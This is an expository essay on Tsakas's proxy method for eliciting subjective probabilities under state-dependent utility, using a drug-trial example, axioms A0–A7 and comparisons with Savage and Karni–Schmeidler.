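Tsakas also offers proxies for patients who are not eligible for a convenient trial. One is a gene that half of all men carry and that is correlated with recovery but has no other effect. The wife does not know whether her husband carries it. Nobody has intervened in his treatment here, so her actual belief is her overall one, averaged over both possibilities, and the uninformative event is the whole of T. If she gave the same answers as before, 0.80 and 0.40, to the corresponding questions about the gene, her belief would be 0.25 rather than 0.10, because we take a different event to be uninformative.

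In the case of the charlatan, the wife hears that a doctor has read her husband's file and predicts that he will recover. The doctor is equally likely to be an expert or a charlatan whose predictions are random. If he is a charlatan, she has no reason to change her mind. If her husband recovers, the doctor is more likely to be an expert.

The 2022 version explains why the even odds need care. Suppose half the doctors in a pool are experts and half are charlatans. Experts predict recovery for 80% of the patients who will recover and 20% of those who won't, while charlatans predict it for half of each group. We pick a doctor at random, and he predicts recovery. A wife who gives recovery a probability of 0.1 wouldn't expect an expert to predict it, so she lowers her probability that he is one from 0.5 to 0.34. A wife who gives recovery a probability of 0.9 raises hers to 0.60. So we don't know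 the odds that either wife accepts after hearing the forecast unless we already know her belief about recovery.

Both wives would answer 0.62 for "expert" if he recovers and 0.29 if he does not, because these numbers depend only on how reliable the doctors are. If we assumed odds of one half, we would wrongly conclude that each wife gives her husband an even chance.

### Mixing forecasts with noise

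Tsakas solves this by announcing the proportion of experts among the doctors who made the favourable forecast, rather than among all the doctors. In the urn procedure he describes, an analyst collects forecasts from doctors, medical students or AI tools, and puts a green ball in the urn for each forecast of recovery and a red ball for each forecast of paralysis. The analyst then adds some noise balls, half of them green and half red, and draws a ball at random. If it is green, he tells the wife this and what proportion of the green balls are real forecasts. He then asks her how likely the ball is to be a real forecast if her husband recovers, and how likely if he does not.

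Tsakas argues that this means a suitable proxy is available in essentially every case. The analyst does not need to know how reliable the wife thinks the forecasters are, as long as she thinks they know something.

However, the announcement that fixes the odds also seems to remove the correlation the method needs. Suppose the wife is told that half of the green balls are real forecasts. The urn might contain four real green balls and four noise ones, or seven of each. Learning that her husband has recovered might persuade her that seven is more likely than four, but a randomly drawn green ball has a one-half chance of being real in both cases. If she reasons carefully, she will answer 0.5 to both questions. Linear independence then fails, and we can learn nothing about her belief from her answers.

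By Tsakas's calculation, a wife with a belief of 0.1 who trusts the forecasters as much as the experts above would answer about 0.75 and 0.43. She would be overlooking that the announced proportion already takes account of the forecasters' predictions. The analyst could instead quote the proportion among past favourable forecasts for other patients. But if the wife thinks her husband's prospects are worse than theirs, she should think a favourable forecast for him is more likely to be noise, which brings back the problem with the pool of doctors.

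The trial and the gene avoid this difficulty because a coin or a known population frequency sets the odds, so they don't depend on a forecast. The 2022 version suggests several similar interventions. A presidential candidate could randomize whether to run an extra online campaign, then ask an adviser how likely it is that the campaign ran, first supposing that the candidate wins and then that he loses. A railway could double its ticket inspectors at random to find out how likely fare dodgers think they are to get caught. These are better proxies than the urn, but they cost more, and many questions have no suitable intervention, as when a patient has a disease with no treatment to randomize.

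### Side effects, hope and regret

The no-stakes condition is easy to doubt in the trial. Tsakas assumes the drug is known to have no side effects that matter to the wife. Suppose instead that it causes complications that cost money to treat, but only in patients who stay paralysed. If a dollar is worth about 23% more to her when he has had the drug and remains paralysed, she will answer 0.45 for paralysis instead of 0.40. The implied belief then falls to 0.057, the same value as if she had answered 0.45 by mistake.

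Hope and regret distort her answers only if they change the value of an extra dollar to her. If her husband stays paralysed and she learns that he got the placebo, she may be bitter that a coin toss denied him the drug. Her bitterness makes one outcome worse than another, but it need not change the value of a dollar. It would do so if regret made her spend heavily on private treatment. Tsakas defends the condition by saying that she will not care which treatment her husband had, which is more than the method requires.

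Some people have a stake in the proxy out of pride. In one of the 2022 examples, a mathematics student enters a contest, and a coin toss determines whether her opponents receive training beforehand. Whether she wins or loses, she would rather have faced trained opponents. Tsakas suggests telling her instead that a small sample of opponents did worse than her, and that this report is true with probability one half. But fixing the odds of a report after she has heard it raises the same difficulty as the doctor's forecast.

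A contestant can also influence the result. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) discusses research on whether people might fail a test on purpose to earn more from predictions about passing it. The proxy questions could create a similar temptation. Under the quadratic rule, accurate answers of 0.80 and 0.40 earn $84 and $76 on average, so the contestant has a small reason to bring about the state in which she is surer about the proxy.

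### Distrust and unintended news

The wife may not believe that the coin was fair. Suppose she suspects that the doctors favoured her husband, and thinks the probability that he got the drug is 0.6. If she gives him a 0.10 chance of recovery without the drug and 0.40 with it, her honest answers for the probability that he got the drug are 0.86 if he recovers and 0.50 if he is paralysed. An analyst who assumes even odds will calculate from these answers that she thinks recovery without the drug is impossible. Even if she thought the probability that he got the drug was only 0.55, the analyst would calculate her belief about recovery without it as about 0.045 instead of 0.10.

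She would give the same answers, 0.86 and 0.50, if she trusted the coin but a dollar were worth 50% more to her whenever he had taken the drug. The analyst can't tell from her answers whether she distrusts the coin or values money differently depending on whether he took the drug. Her bets on the recovery had the same kind of problem, but it should be less severe with the proxy.

We can't fix this by asking her for her overall probability that he got the drug. Because the drug makes recovery more likely, money she receives if he got the drug is more likely to come when he recovers, which is when she values it most. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers, and she holds the beliefs in our table, the quadratic rule would lead her to report 0.79 when she believes 0.50. It would help more to let her watch the coin toss without seeing the result, or to have someone she trusts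 supervise it. The gene works only if she accepts the frequency among all men as the probability for her husband, which she should not do if she knows that his brothers carry it.

The announcement may change her belief about his recovery. If she thinks that doctors admit only promising patients to trials, news of his eligibility might raise her probability of recovery without the drug from 0.10 to 0.15. We would then correctly infer a belief of 0.15, but she did not hold that belief when she chose her insurance. Combining the new belief with the old choices would give a relative value of 51 for a dollar instead of 81. We could avoid this error by asking her about insurance again, on the supposition that he got the placebo.

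A placebo effect causes a related problem. If she thinks that taking part may itself help him, her belief given the placebo is higher than it would be without the trial. Tsakas avoids this by assuming that the husband does not know he is in the trial, which is hard to arrange because trials normally require consent. If this assumption seems doubtful, he suggests using the gene instead.

### Reasoning backwards

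The wife must reason from an outcome back to a treatment, and people often confuse the probability of a cause given its effect with the probability of the effect given its cause. She thinks the powerful drug would raise her husband's chance of recovery from 0.10 to 0.70. When we ask how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, she may instead tell us how likely he is to recover if he got the drug. She would then answer 0.70 for recovery and 0.30 for paralysis, instead of 0.875 and 0.25. The implied belief would be 0.30, and we could not tell from her answers that she had made a mistake.

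She may also understand the question but respond too weakly to evidence. The 2022 version accounts for this with a model from the economist David Grether, in which a person raises the likelihoods to some power c before applying Bayes's rule. Bayesian reasoning corresponds to c = 1. Another parameter sets how much weight the person gives to the prior odds, but it has no effect when those odds are even, which is a good reason to use a fair coin.

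Suppose c is 0.5. The wife's odds on the drug are the square root of 4, or 2 to 1, if he recovers, and the square root of 2/3 if he stays paralysed. So she answers 0.67 and 0.45, and the uncorrected calculation gives a belief of 0.155. If we know c, we can square her odds before the calculation and recover 0.10. Tsakas proposes estimating c from separate tasks, such as inferring which urn a ball came from.

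This correction assumes that she reasons about her husband as she does about urns. That assumption is least plausible when we suspect her of wishful thinking, which may affect how she interprets the supposed recovery as well as what she believed before. Tsakas acknowledges that updating biases, complex payment rules and the need for contingent reasoning all matter in practice, but regards them as separate from the identification problem. They are logically separate, since they would cause trouble even for someone with no stakes in anything. But asking the wife directly would not require her to reason backwards, so the proxy improves on the direct question only if the errors it adds are smaller than the distortion it removes.

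### Instrumental variables

Tsakas compares a proxy to an *instrumental variable* in econometrics. Suppose an economist wants to know how much an extra year of schooling raises earnings. She can't just compare people with more and less schooling, because they may also differ in ability. Instead, she may look for something that affects how long people stay in school but has no other connection with their earnings, such as how far from a college they grew up. This replaces the implausible assumption that schooling is unrelated to ability with a more plausible one about distance.

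The proxy also replaces one assumption with another. Instead of assuming that the wife has no stakes in her husband's recovery, we assume that she has no stakes in his treatment once we fix whether he recovers. Researchers choose an instrument or proxy after seeing the problem, so they can look for one that makes the assumption believable. Tsakas attributes the success of instrumental variables to this flexibility, and points out that a single suitable proxy is enough.

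Economists worry about weak instruments because they barely affect the variable of interest and so magnify small errors. The feeble drug has the same problem. A researcher who is free to choose the proxy may also try several and stop at the one that gives the belief he expected. It would be better to choose the proxy before seeing any answers, or to use two and compare them. If the trial and the gene give beliefs of 0.10 and 0.30 for the same woman, at least one of them fails a condition or she has made an error. Agreement would be reassuring, though both could be wrong in the same way.

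An instrumental-variable estimate uses data on many people, so individual errors tend to average out, whereas the proxy method relies on a few answers from one person. A researcher who pools answers from a group must keep each person's answers together. Suppose that one wife answers 0.80 for recovery and 0.40 for paralysis, and another answers 0.60 and 0.20. With a fair coin, their beliefs are 0.10 and 0.60. If we didn't know which answers came from the same wife, we could also pair 0.80 with 0.20 and 0.60 with 0.40, which would give beliefs of 0.20 and 0.40.

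*Belief Identification in Populations* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and Muniz-Langle, 2026) studies a more general version of this difficulty. An analyst can recover a single Bayesian agent's full belief from the agent's beliefs about a suitable collection of yes-or-no events. But if the data are anonymous and give only a separate distribution of the population's beliefs for each event, the analyst may be unable to recover the distribution of full beliefs.

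### Experiments

No published experiment appears to have used a proxy to identify anyone's belief, though the method has interested some theorists. *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024) notes in passing that a suitable proxy is a clever way to elicit beliefs. Tsakas also mentions an experiment by the economist Michael Thaler, who tested for politically motivated reasoning by asking people how likely a news source was to be truthful. Thaler's design resembles the charlatan example, but it requires directly measuring each person's median belief about the underlying fact, and stakes may distort that measurement.

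The closest experiment on removing such distortions takes a different approach. In *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020) asked people how likely they were to have placed in the top half on a task. The usual method, matching probabilities, compares bets on their own performance with bets on a random device. Many people may bet on themselves because they like doing so, even when they think the device offers better odds. Benoît and colleagues therefore also had people choose between bets on their own performance in two different tasks, so either choice was a bet on themselves.

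Under the usual method, people reported beliefs about themselves that were 18% higher than their true beliefs, as measured by the new method. The average belief under the new method was 54%, compared with 50% in a rational population. At least 68% of what researchers would normally have called overconfidence was deliberate overreporting. These results suggest that stakes can distort measured beliefs considerably even in a laboratory. They don't show whether people can answer the conditional questions that a proxy requires.

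An experimenter could test that by drawing one of two states at random, with a known chance of 0.1 for the first, and promising to multiply all of a subject's winnings by nine if the first occurs. A risk-neutral subject who understands the quadratic scoring rule should then report 0.5 when asked directly about the first state. If questions about a proxy brought the answer close to 0.1, we would have some evidence that people can do the reasoning, though not that a real wife has no stakes in her husband's treatment.

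## The axioms, and which assumptions choices can test

Nobody sets the wife's stakes as an experimenter can set a subject's, so it would help if her choices could show whether the drug trial is a proxy for her husband's recovery. Tsakas examines how far they can. He lists eight axioms (A0 to A7) on a person's ranking of acts and argues that a ranking satisfies them exactly when it could have come from someone for whom the second matter, here the drug trial, is a proxy. If her choices satisfy the axioms, they therefore show only that the trial could be a proxy for her.

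The acts now cover both matters, so each assigns a prize to each of four cells: recovery on the drug, recovery on the placebo, paralysis on the drug and paralysis on the placebo. As in Anscombe and Aumann's model, a prize may be a lottery with known odds. We write f ≽ g if the wife likes act f at least as much as act g, and f ∼ g if she is indifferent. In every cell, the mixture λf + (1 − λ)h gives her f's prize with chance λ and h's prize otherwise.

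### The axioms of expected utility

The first five axioms are standard and have nothing to do with proxies.

| Axiom | Condition | Choices that would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| A0, full support | No cell is null | She is indifferent among all prizes that she could receive only if he recovers on the placebo |
| A1, completeness | f ≽ g or g ≽ f | She keeps whichever of two tickets she already holds, even if we add $100 to the other, which suggests that she has no ranking of the two |
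| A2, transitivity | If f ≽ g and g ≽ h, then f ≽ h | She takes f over g, g over h, and h over f |
| A3, continuity | The acts at least as good as f form a closed set, and so do the acts no better than f | She prefers $100 to $50, but prefers the $50 to any gamble between $100 and losing her home, however small the chance of the loss |
| A4, independence | f ≽ g if and only if λf + (1 − λ)h ≽ λg + (1 − λ)h | She is indifferent between a ticket on recovery and a ticket on paralysis, but would pay extra to let a coin decide which of them counts |

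(Tsakas's text prints the same mixture on both sides of A4, which is plainly a slip.)

A ranking that satisfies A1 to A4 has an expected-utility representation, in which the value of an act is the sum over the four cells of

π(s, t) × uₛₜ(f(s, t)),

where π(s, t) is the probability of health state s together with treatment t, and the utility function uₛₜ may differ from cell to cell. With A0 added, every cell has a positive probability. The old problem remains, since we can still change π and rescale the utilities to compensate. Tsakas treats these axioms as prerequisites, because the problem of identifying beliefs is only well defined for people who satisfy them.

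He also remarks that we could do without A0, because choices reveal which cells have positive probability and we could work with those alone. This is right only if indifference to money in a cell always means the agent considers the cell impossible, and the devastated Mr Smith is a counterexample. Suppose the wife, like him, would have no use for money if her husband stayed paralysed. An analyst who followed the remark would drop paralysis and treat recovery as certain. Her probability for the drug given recovery would then have to equal the coin's 0.50, but she answers 0.80. So we can at least detect the mistake with the proxy, even though we can't learn her belief from it.

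### The axioms for a proxy

The other three axioms concern the treatment, and a lemma goes with each.

**A5, local state-monotonicity.** For any two prizes p and q, if the wife prefers p to q in one cell, she also prefers p to q in the other cell with the same health state. She would violate this if she preferred a sure $50 to an even chance of $120 when her husband recovers on the placebo, but preferred the gamble when he recovers on the drug. Anscombe and Aumann's monotonicity axiom also requires her preferences to agree across health states. A5 is weaker, so it allows the wife's utility to be q² if her husband recovers and q if he stays paralysed.

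Given A0 to A4, a ranking satisfies A5 if and only if it has a representation in which utility depends on health but not on treatment. By Tsakas's first lemma, all such representations share the same conditional beliefs about the treatment. The proof applies Anscombe and Aumann's theorem twice, once to the wife's preferences given recovery and once to her preferences given paralysis. Her conditional beliefs are 0.80 given recovery and 0.40 given paralysis. Her choices don't determine the probability she assigns to recovery. They fit a probability of 0.25 if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when her husband recovers as when he is paralyzed, and a probability of 0.5 if it is worth 27 times as much.

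**A6, objective mixture indifference.** This axiom brings in the coin. Fix a better act and a worse act, f⁺ and f⁻, whose prizes depend only on his health, with f⁺ better in every cell. Call an act a *treatment ticket* if what it yields in each cell is as good to her as a certain chance of f⁺'s prize, with f⁻'s prize otherwise, and this chance depends only on the treatment. For any treatment ticket f, let f° be the act that ignores the actual treatment and runs a fresh lottery with the objective odds p(t):

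f°(s) = Σₜ p(t) × f(s, t).

A6 requires that for some choice of f⁺ and f⁻, f ∼ f° for every treatment ticket f.

Consider a ticket that pays a prize if he got the drug and nothing if he got the placebo. The corresponding f° tosses a new coin for the same prize. If the prize is $100 in both health states, she prefers the drug ticket, because the drug makes recovery more likely and she values money more if he recovers. But suppose that the prize is $100 if he recovers and $8,100 if he stays paralysed. The drug ticket is then worth

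0.20 × 81 × 100 + 0.30 × 8,100 = 4,050,

and the coin ticket is worth

0.5 × (0.25 × 81 × 100 + 0.75 × 8,100) = 4,050.

She is indifferent, and at these odds she would be only if the prizes were in the ratio of 81 to 1. Prizes in that ratio have equal value to her in the two health states. An analyst who trusts the coin could therefore adjust the prizes until she was indifferent and learn what a dollar is worth to her without first working out her belief.

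By the second lemma, a ranking that satisfies A0 to A5 also satisfies A6 if and only if some weighted average of her conditional beliefs, with positive weights on the health states, equals the objective odds. She would violate A6 if her answers were 0.80 and 0.60. She would then think the drug was more likely than heads on a fair coin whether or not he recovers, so she would prefer the drug ticket whatever the prizes. Tsakas concedes that A6 is unusual for an axiom about preferences, since it refers to odds that don't come from those preferences.

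**A7, unique extension.** Suppose a second ranking ≽′ also satisfies A0 to A5, matches hers given recovery and given paralysis, and orders all the treatment tickets as she does. A7 then requires ≽′ to match her ranking of every act whose prizes lie between those of f⁻ and f⁺.

A person violates A7 if she would bet on the drug at the same odds whether the patient recovers or not. Two women with the same utilities might both answer 0.50 to both questions, while one gives recovery a probability of 0.25 and the other 0.75. They disagree about bets on the recovery but agree about every treatment ticket, so we can't tell them apart by their answers about the treatment. By the third lemma, A7 is equivalent to the linear independence of the conditional beliefs.

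Tsakas's printed version of A7 omits the requirement that the two rankings match given each health state. Without that requirement, the axiom is too strong, and even the wife violates it. Another woman could share the wife's utilities and her 0.25 for recovery, but think the drug useless and answer 0.50 twice. She would order the treatment tickets in the $100 and $8,100 example exactly as the wife does, but would order other acts differently. The proof of the lemma uses the missing requirement, so adding it to the axiom repairs the result.

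### Theorem 3

With that repair, by Tsakas's Theorem 3, a ranking satisfies A0 to A7 if and only if it has a representation with three features: utility does not vary with the treatment for a given state of health, the overall probabilities for the treatment equal the objective odds, and the conditional beliefs about the treatment are linearly independent. Tsakas calls such a representation *proxy-consistent*. Its joint belief, π̄, is unique.

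If the trial is a proxy for the wife, her actual belief and utility form a proxy-consistent representation, so her choices must satisfy every axiom. If they violate one, the trial is not a proxy for her, or she does not maximize expected utility. Her choices may not show why the violation occurred. For example, when both her answers are above 0.50, she may distrust the coin, want money more when he has had the drug, or have misunderstood the question.

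The reverse inference fails. Even if all the axioms hold, we can't conclude that π̄ is what she believes, because that requires three further agreements:

1. The objective odds for the treatment agree with her actual overall belief about it.
2. The conditional beliefs in the representation agree with her actual conditional beliefs about the treatment.
3. The representation's belief about recovery, given the uninformative event, agrees with her actual belief, the one she would hold without the trial.

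None of the axioms states any of these, since they involve only her ranking and the published odds. The third agreement can fail even if the first two hold. If there is a placebo effect, for example, π̄ may match her beliefs about the trial exactly and still be wrong for a husband who never entered a trial.

Tsakas counts linear independence as testable, but only if we first assume that she has no stakes in the treatment given his health. Without that assumption, her two reports might differ because of what money is worth to her rather than because she thinks the drug works.

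### A wrong belief that satisfies every axiom

Suppose that men who recover on the drug regain their stamina sooner than men who recover on the placebo. The wife has more use for money if her husband recovers on the drug, so a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to her then as it is if he recovers on the placebo. Her beliefs are unchanged, and the analyst doesn't know about this difference in stamina.

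Given recovery, her actual odds on the drug are 4 to 1. The scoring rule multiplies them by 1.5, so she reports odds of 6 to 1, or 0.857, instead of 0.80. Her report given paralysis is still 0.40. The analyst solves

0.857λ + 0.40(1 − λ) = 0.50

and finds that λ is about 0.219. Given the placebo, her belief in recovery comes out as 0.0625 instead of 0.10. That makes the odds of paralysis 15 to 1, so her insurance choices now imply that a dollar is worth 9 × 15 = 135 times as much to her if he recovers, instead of 81.

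The table compares what she actually believes and values with the representation that the analyst finds.

| Cell | Actual belief | Actual value of a dollar | Represented belief | Represented value of a dollar | Product, the same for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovers, drug | 0.20 | 121.5 | 0.1875 | 129.6 | 24.3 |
| Recovers, placebo | 0.05 | 81 | 0.03125 | 129.6 | 4.05 |
| Paralysed, drug | 0.30 | 1 | 0.3125 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
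| Paralysed, placebo | 0.45 | 1 | 0.46875 | 0.96 | 0.45 |

Since the products are equal in every cell, the two pairs rank all acts the same way. The analyst's pair is proxy-consistent because the value of a dollar does not vary with the treatment, the drug has a total probability of 0.50, and the conditional beliefs differ. By Theorem 3, her choices satisfy every axiom. Even the test with the drug ticket and the coin ticket gives the expected result. She is indifferent when the prizes are $100 and $13,500, and so is a woman who has no stake in the treatment and really does give recovery a probability of 0.0625.

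The first agreement holds here, since she believes that the coin was fair. The second fails, and the third fails as a result.

If such a stake makes a dollar worth k times as much to her when he recovers on the drug as when he recovers on the placebo, these numbers give an inferred belief of 1/(12k − 2). That is 0.25 if k = 0.5 and about 0.045 if k = 2. The stake breaks an axiom only if k is 0.25 or less. Her report given recovery is then 0.50 or below, so no positive weights can average her two reports to 0.50, and A6 fails. However much more she values money when he recovers on the drug, her choices satisfy all eight axioms.

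Econometricians can likewise refute the validity of an instrumental variable with data but can't confirm it. Kitagawa (2015), in *A Test for Instrument Validity*, studied treatments that people either receive or don't. He showed that the strongest testable implication of a valid instrument is that certain probability densities calculated from the data are never negative. These densities describe the outcomes of people whose treatment depends on the instrument. A negative density refutes the instrument, much as the lack of positive weights refutes a proxy. But an invalid instrument can still produce no negative densities, so researchers have to defend it with what they know about the subject, such as colleges or drugs.

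### Small worlds and large ones

Savage's book already contains a version of this difficulty. According to *A parsimonious theory of evidence-based choice* (2016), he wrote to Aumann that his discussion of small worlds reflected his awareness of the problem with state-independent utility.

In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) considers a man named Jones who is thinking of buying a convertible. We may treat the car as a definite consequence, but how much Jones will enjoy it depends on whether he can arrange a long holiday somewhere warm. So what looks like a consequence in a small world is an uncertain act in the "grand world", which covers everything that matters to him. The same is true of the wife's $90,000.

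Savage asked when the probabilities we find in a small world are the person's real ones. He called a small world a *pseudo-microcosm* if it satisfies all his postulates, and a *microcosm* if it also yields the right probabilities. He then derived a formula for the probability Q(B) that a pseudo-microcosm assigns to an event B. If P(B) is the real probability, and D is the gain in utility from getting a better consequence instead of a worse one, then

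Q(B) = P(B) × (expected D given B) / (expected D).

For the wife's recovery problem, this is 0.1 × 81 / (0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.9, the number we inferred from her insurance choices. Q equals P only if the expected gain is the same whichever event occurs, that is, if she has no stakes. Savage could not see how to verify that condition without taking the grand world much too seriously. He thought people were unlikely to mistake a pseudo-microcosm for a real microcosm in practice, but called the lack of a usable criterion "ground for caution".

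He felt sure of the condition in one kind of case, however. The numbers drawn in a lottery are irrelevant to an ordinary person's life, except through the lottery's own rules, so a car is worth the same to that person whichever number comes up. The coin in the drug trial is relevant to the woman's life because it affects her husband's health. The no-stakes assumption is that the coin becomes irrelevant in the same way as the lottery numbers once we know whether he has recovered.

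Adding a proxy moves us from the small world of the husband's health to a larger one that includes his treatment. In Savage's picture, a larger world describes the same possibilities in more detail. Tsakas points out that the trial instead adds states the wife had ruled out, since she had not considered that her husband might get the drug. Her original ranking of bets on his health should therefore match her new ranking supposing he got the placebo, but not her new overall ranking. Before the trial, she would pay up to $10,000 for $100,000 of cover. Once she knows about the trial, her probability of recovery is 0.25 and she should pay only about $3,600, though she should still pay $10,000 for cover that applies only if he got the placebo, with the premium refunded otherwise. The gene is closer to Savage's picture, since her husband either carried it or did not before anyone mentioned it.

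We can also refute the assumptions by testing that prediction about the placebo. If she would pay only $6,000 for the placebo-only cover, the trial has changed either her opinion of his prospects without the drug or what money is worth to her. But paying $10,000 would not confirm the assumptions, because she pays exactly that in the stamina example, where she has an extra use for money only if he had the drug.

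A larger world can mislead us in the same way as a smaller one. In the stamina example, Savage's formula gives the drug a probability, given recovery, of 0.8 × 1.5 / (0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.857, which is her distorted report. We could enlarge the world again to include his stamina, but we would then have to ask whether she had stakes in something else. Savage saw that we could stop asking if we had two consequences whose value was the same in every state of the grand world. He admitted that the idea of such a consequence requires taking the grand world pretty seriously.

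### Theorem 3 as a definition

Tsakas notes that a defender of the classical view could use Theorem 3 to define the wife's subjective probability of recovery as π̄'s probability of recovery conditional on the placebo. The three agreements would then no longer be needed, because there would be no separate belief for π̄ to agree with.

This definition has an advantage over the older convention that utility is the same in every state. In the original case without the stamina effect, the wife accepts that a fair coin decided her husband's treatment, and a proxy-consistent representation gives the drug a probability of 0.50. The older convention, applied to all four cells, gives about 0.79, which is also what she would report under the quadratic rule if we asked her about the treatment directly. A conventionalist would have to say that she thinks it 79% likely that her husband got the drug, even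 though she accepts that the coin was fair.

However, Baccelli argues that the standard axiomatizations do not satisfactorily ground the measurement of subjective probability in behaviour, and a similar complaint applies to this definition. It selects π̄ on the assumption that the treatment makes no difference to the value of money once we fix his health. In the stamina example that assumption is false, and no choice she could make would show that it is.

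Someone who adopts the definition has to deny that anything went wrong there. Her subjective probability is 0.0625, and the description omits the extra value of money after a recovery on the drug. If we asked her about a gene in which she had no stake, the same definition would give 0.10. A realist would conclude that at least one of the two was not a proxy. On the definitional reading, she has one subjective probability relative to the trial and another relative to the gene. Tsakas considers the freedom to choose a proxy the main attraction of his method, but on this reading whoever chooses the proxy also chooses her belief.

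This does no harm when predicting her bets. But as Tsakas stressed in 2022, some investors and researchers want beliefs for other purposes. They can't use a number that depends on the choice of proxy unless there is some fact about which proxy was right.

On the definitional reading, there is no actual belief, so the only utility is the one that accompanies each representation. A dollar would be worth 135 times as much to her relative to the trial and 81 times as much relative to the gene, and neither figure could be wrong.

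## Hypothetical comparisons between states

If we can't tell from the wife's bets what a dollar is worth to her in each state, we could ask her whether she would rather have $1,000 and a husband who recovers, or $5,000 and a husband who does not. Nobody can offer her that choice, but she may well have an answer. Enough such answers would place her utilities in both states on one scale, and we could then work out her belief from her ordinary bets. Tsakas instead starts with her belief and uses it to work out her utilities.

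In the examples below, she again assigns a probability of 0.1 to her husband's recovery, and a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. We also need to specify how much she cares about the recovery itself, which we can't infer from her bets. Suppose her utility is 1,000 + 81q if he recovers and q if he stays paralysed, where q is a sum between −10 and 100, in thousands of dollars.

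### Supposing that an event has occurred

In 1973 Peter Fishburn published a theory in which the agent ranks acts on the supposition that some event has occurred. She might compare "$20,000, given that he recovers" with "$90,000, given that he stays paralysed". The value of an act with no supposition is the average of its values given each state, weighted by how probable she believes each state to be.

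Suppose a woman cares less about her husband's recovery than the wife does, with a utility of 50 + q if he recovers and q if he doesn't. For her, getting nothing given that he recovers is as good as getting $50,000 given that he stays paralysed. Suppose also that getting nothing, with no supposition about his health, is as good for her as getting $5,000 given that he stays paralysed. Her present prospects then have a utility of 5, and his recovery has a utility of 50, so she gives his recovery a probability of 5/50, or 0.1.

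This works because some sum of money would make up for the paralysis. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, point out that Fishburn made a similar assumption about any two events that can't both occur, namely that the agent never prefers everything she could get given one to everything she could get given the other. The wife violates this assumption, because losing $10,000 with a healthy husband has a utility of 190, while gaining $100,000 with a paralysed one has a utility of 100. Karni and Schmeidler wanted a theory that covered life insurance, where such preferences are normal, and they note that Fishburn later criticized the assumption.

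### Stipulating the probabilities

In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) have the agent suppose that the states have stipulated probabilities, instead of supposing that an event occurs. She ranks acts under this supposition, and an axiom requires her actual preferences to be consistent with that hypothetical ranking.

Suppose we ask the wife to imagine that her husband has a 0.5 chance of recovery. She says she would then give up $8,100 in the state where he stays paralysed to gain $100 in the state where he recovers. Because the odds are even, this means a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. In reality, she would give up only $900 for the same $100. If the odds are all that differs between the two situations, her actual odds of recovery must be 9/81, or 1 to 9.

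Wakker (1987), in *Subjective Probabilities for State Dependent Continuous Utility*, describes this as a way to recover a unique probability once we know the hypothetical preferences. He adapted the original theorem, which applied to lotteries over prizes, to other sets of consequences, such as a continuous range of sums of money.

However, *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* objects that the stipulated probability is arbitrary, so the method doesn't guarantee a unique belief. For example, suppose the wife can't put her own opinion aside. Asked to imagine a chance of 0.5, she ranks acts as she always does and offers $900 for $100. We would infer that a dollar is worth nine times as much to her if he recovers, and that she believes his chance of recovery is 0.5. If we had stipulated 0.8, we would have inferred 0.8. Either way, her hypothetical ranking is identical to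 her actual one, so checking them for consistency wouldn't reveal the problem.

Stipulating two probabilities would expose the mistake. The odds of recovery are nine times as high at a probability of 0.9 as at 0.5, so if she takes both stipulations seriously, she will give up nine times as much at 0.9.

### Lotteries over prizes and states

Karni and Schmeidler's earlier system, developed without Vind, requires more of the agent. She ranks both ordinary acts and *prize-state lotteries*, which assign probabilities to pairs such as "$1,000 and he recovers". Each lottery specifies how likely each state is, so she can evaluate it without relying on her own beliefs about the states. Each of the two rankings satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

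A consistency axiom connects the two rankings. It applies to any two prize-state lotteries that give every state a positive chance and differ only in the prizes they offer in one state. Each lottery has a corresponding act, which offers the same prizes with the same relative chances within each state, but nature determines which state occurs. Unless the state where the prizes differ is null, the agent must rank the two acts in the same order as the two lotteries. For example, the wife prefers a sure $60,000 to an even chance of $100,000 when a hypothetical lottery makes her husband recover, so she must have the same preference between real tickets that pay only if he recovers. The axiom does not restrict how she compares prizes in different states.

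We begin with her utility, using only hypothetical lotteries. Suppose she is indifferent between these two:

- an even chance of "$1,000 and he recovers" or "$0 and he stays paralysed";
- an even chance of "$0 and he recovers" or "$81,000 and he stays paralysed".

Writing u for utility, s₁ for recovery and s₂ for paralysis, with money in thousands, we have

½u(1, s₁) + ½u(0, s₂) = ½u(0, s₁) + ½u(81, s₂).

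Rearranging gives

u(1, s₁) − u(0, s₁) = u(81, s₂) − u(0, s₂).

An extra $1,000 if he recovers is therefore worth as much to her as an extra $81,000 if he doesn't. Her choices among lotteries within each state show that her utility is linear in money in both states, so a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he doesn't.

Now we turn to her real choices. Her ranking of acts has a representation that adds up a value w(q, s) for each state, in which probability and utility are still mixed together. By the consistency axiom, w and u rank lotteries over money in the same way within each state. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's uniqueness result then implies that

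w(q, s) = c(s) × u(q, s) + d(s),

where c(s) is positive. We can ignore the constants d(s), because they add the same amount to every act. What remains is expected utility with weights c(s), and dividing each weight by their total turns them into probabilities:

p(s) = c(s) / [c(s₁) + c(s₂)].

Once the utilities are fixed, a single real indifference is enough to find the wife's probabilities. She is indifferent between a ticket that pays $1,000 if her husband recovers and one that pays $9,000 if he stays paralysed. So c(s₁) × 81 = c(s₂) × 9, which makes c(s₂) nine times as large as c(s₁), and her probability of recovery is 0.1. If it were higher, she would prefer the recovery ticket, and if it were lower, she would prefer the other.

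In *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), Karni and Schmeidler generalized the theorem, revised its interpretation, and showed that the axioms are both necessary and sufficient for this kind of representation. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane proved a similar theorem in *State-Dependent Utilities*, the source of the earlier problem with two currencies. In their hypothetical acts, an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state. Since the agent says how she values each prize in each state, nobody has to decide in advance whether the dollar or the euro has a constant value.

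Some consequences can't occur in every state. If the wife herself might die, she can't spend $50,000 on a holiday in the state where she is dead. Karni and Schmeidler allow each state to have its own set of prizes. *Subjectively Expected State-Independent Utility on State-Dependent Consequence Domains* (1997) also starts from the risk of death or serious injury. It uses decision trees in which the agent may even hypothetically choose how probable the states are.

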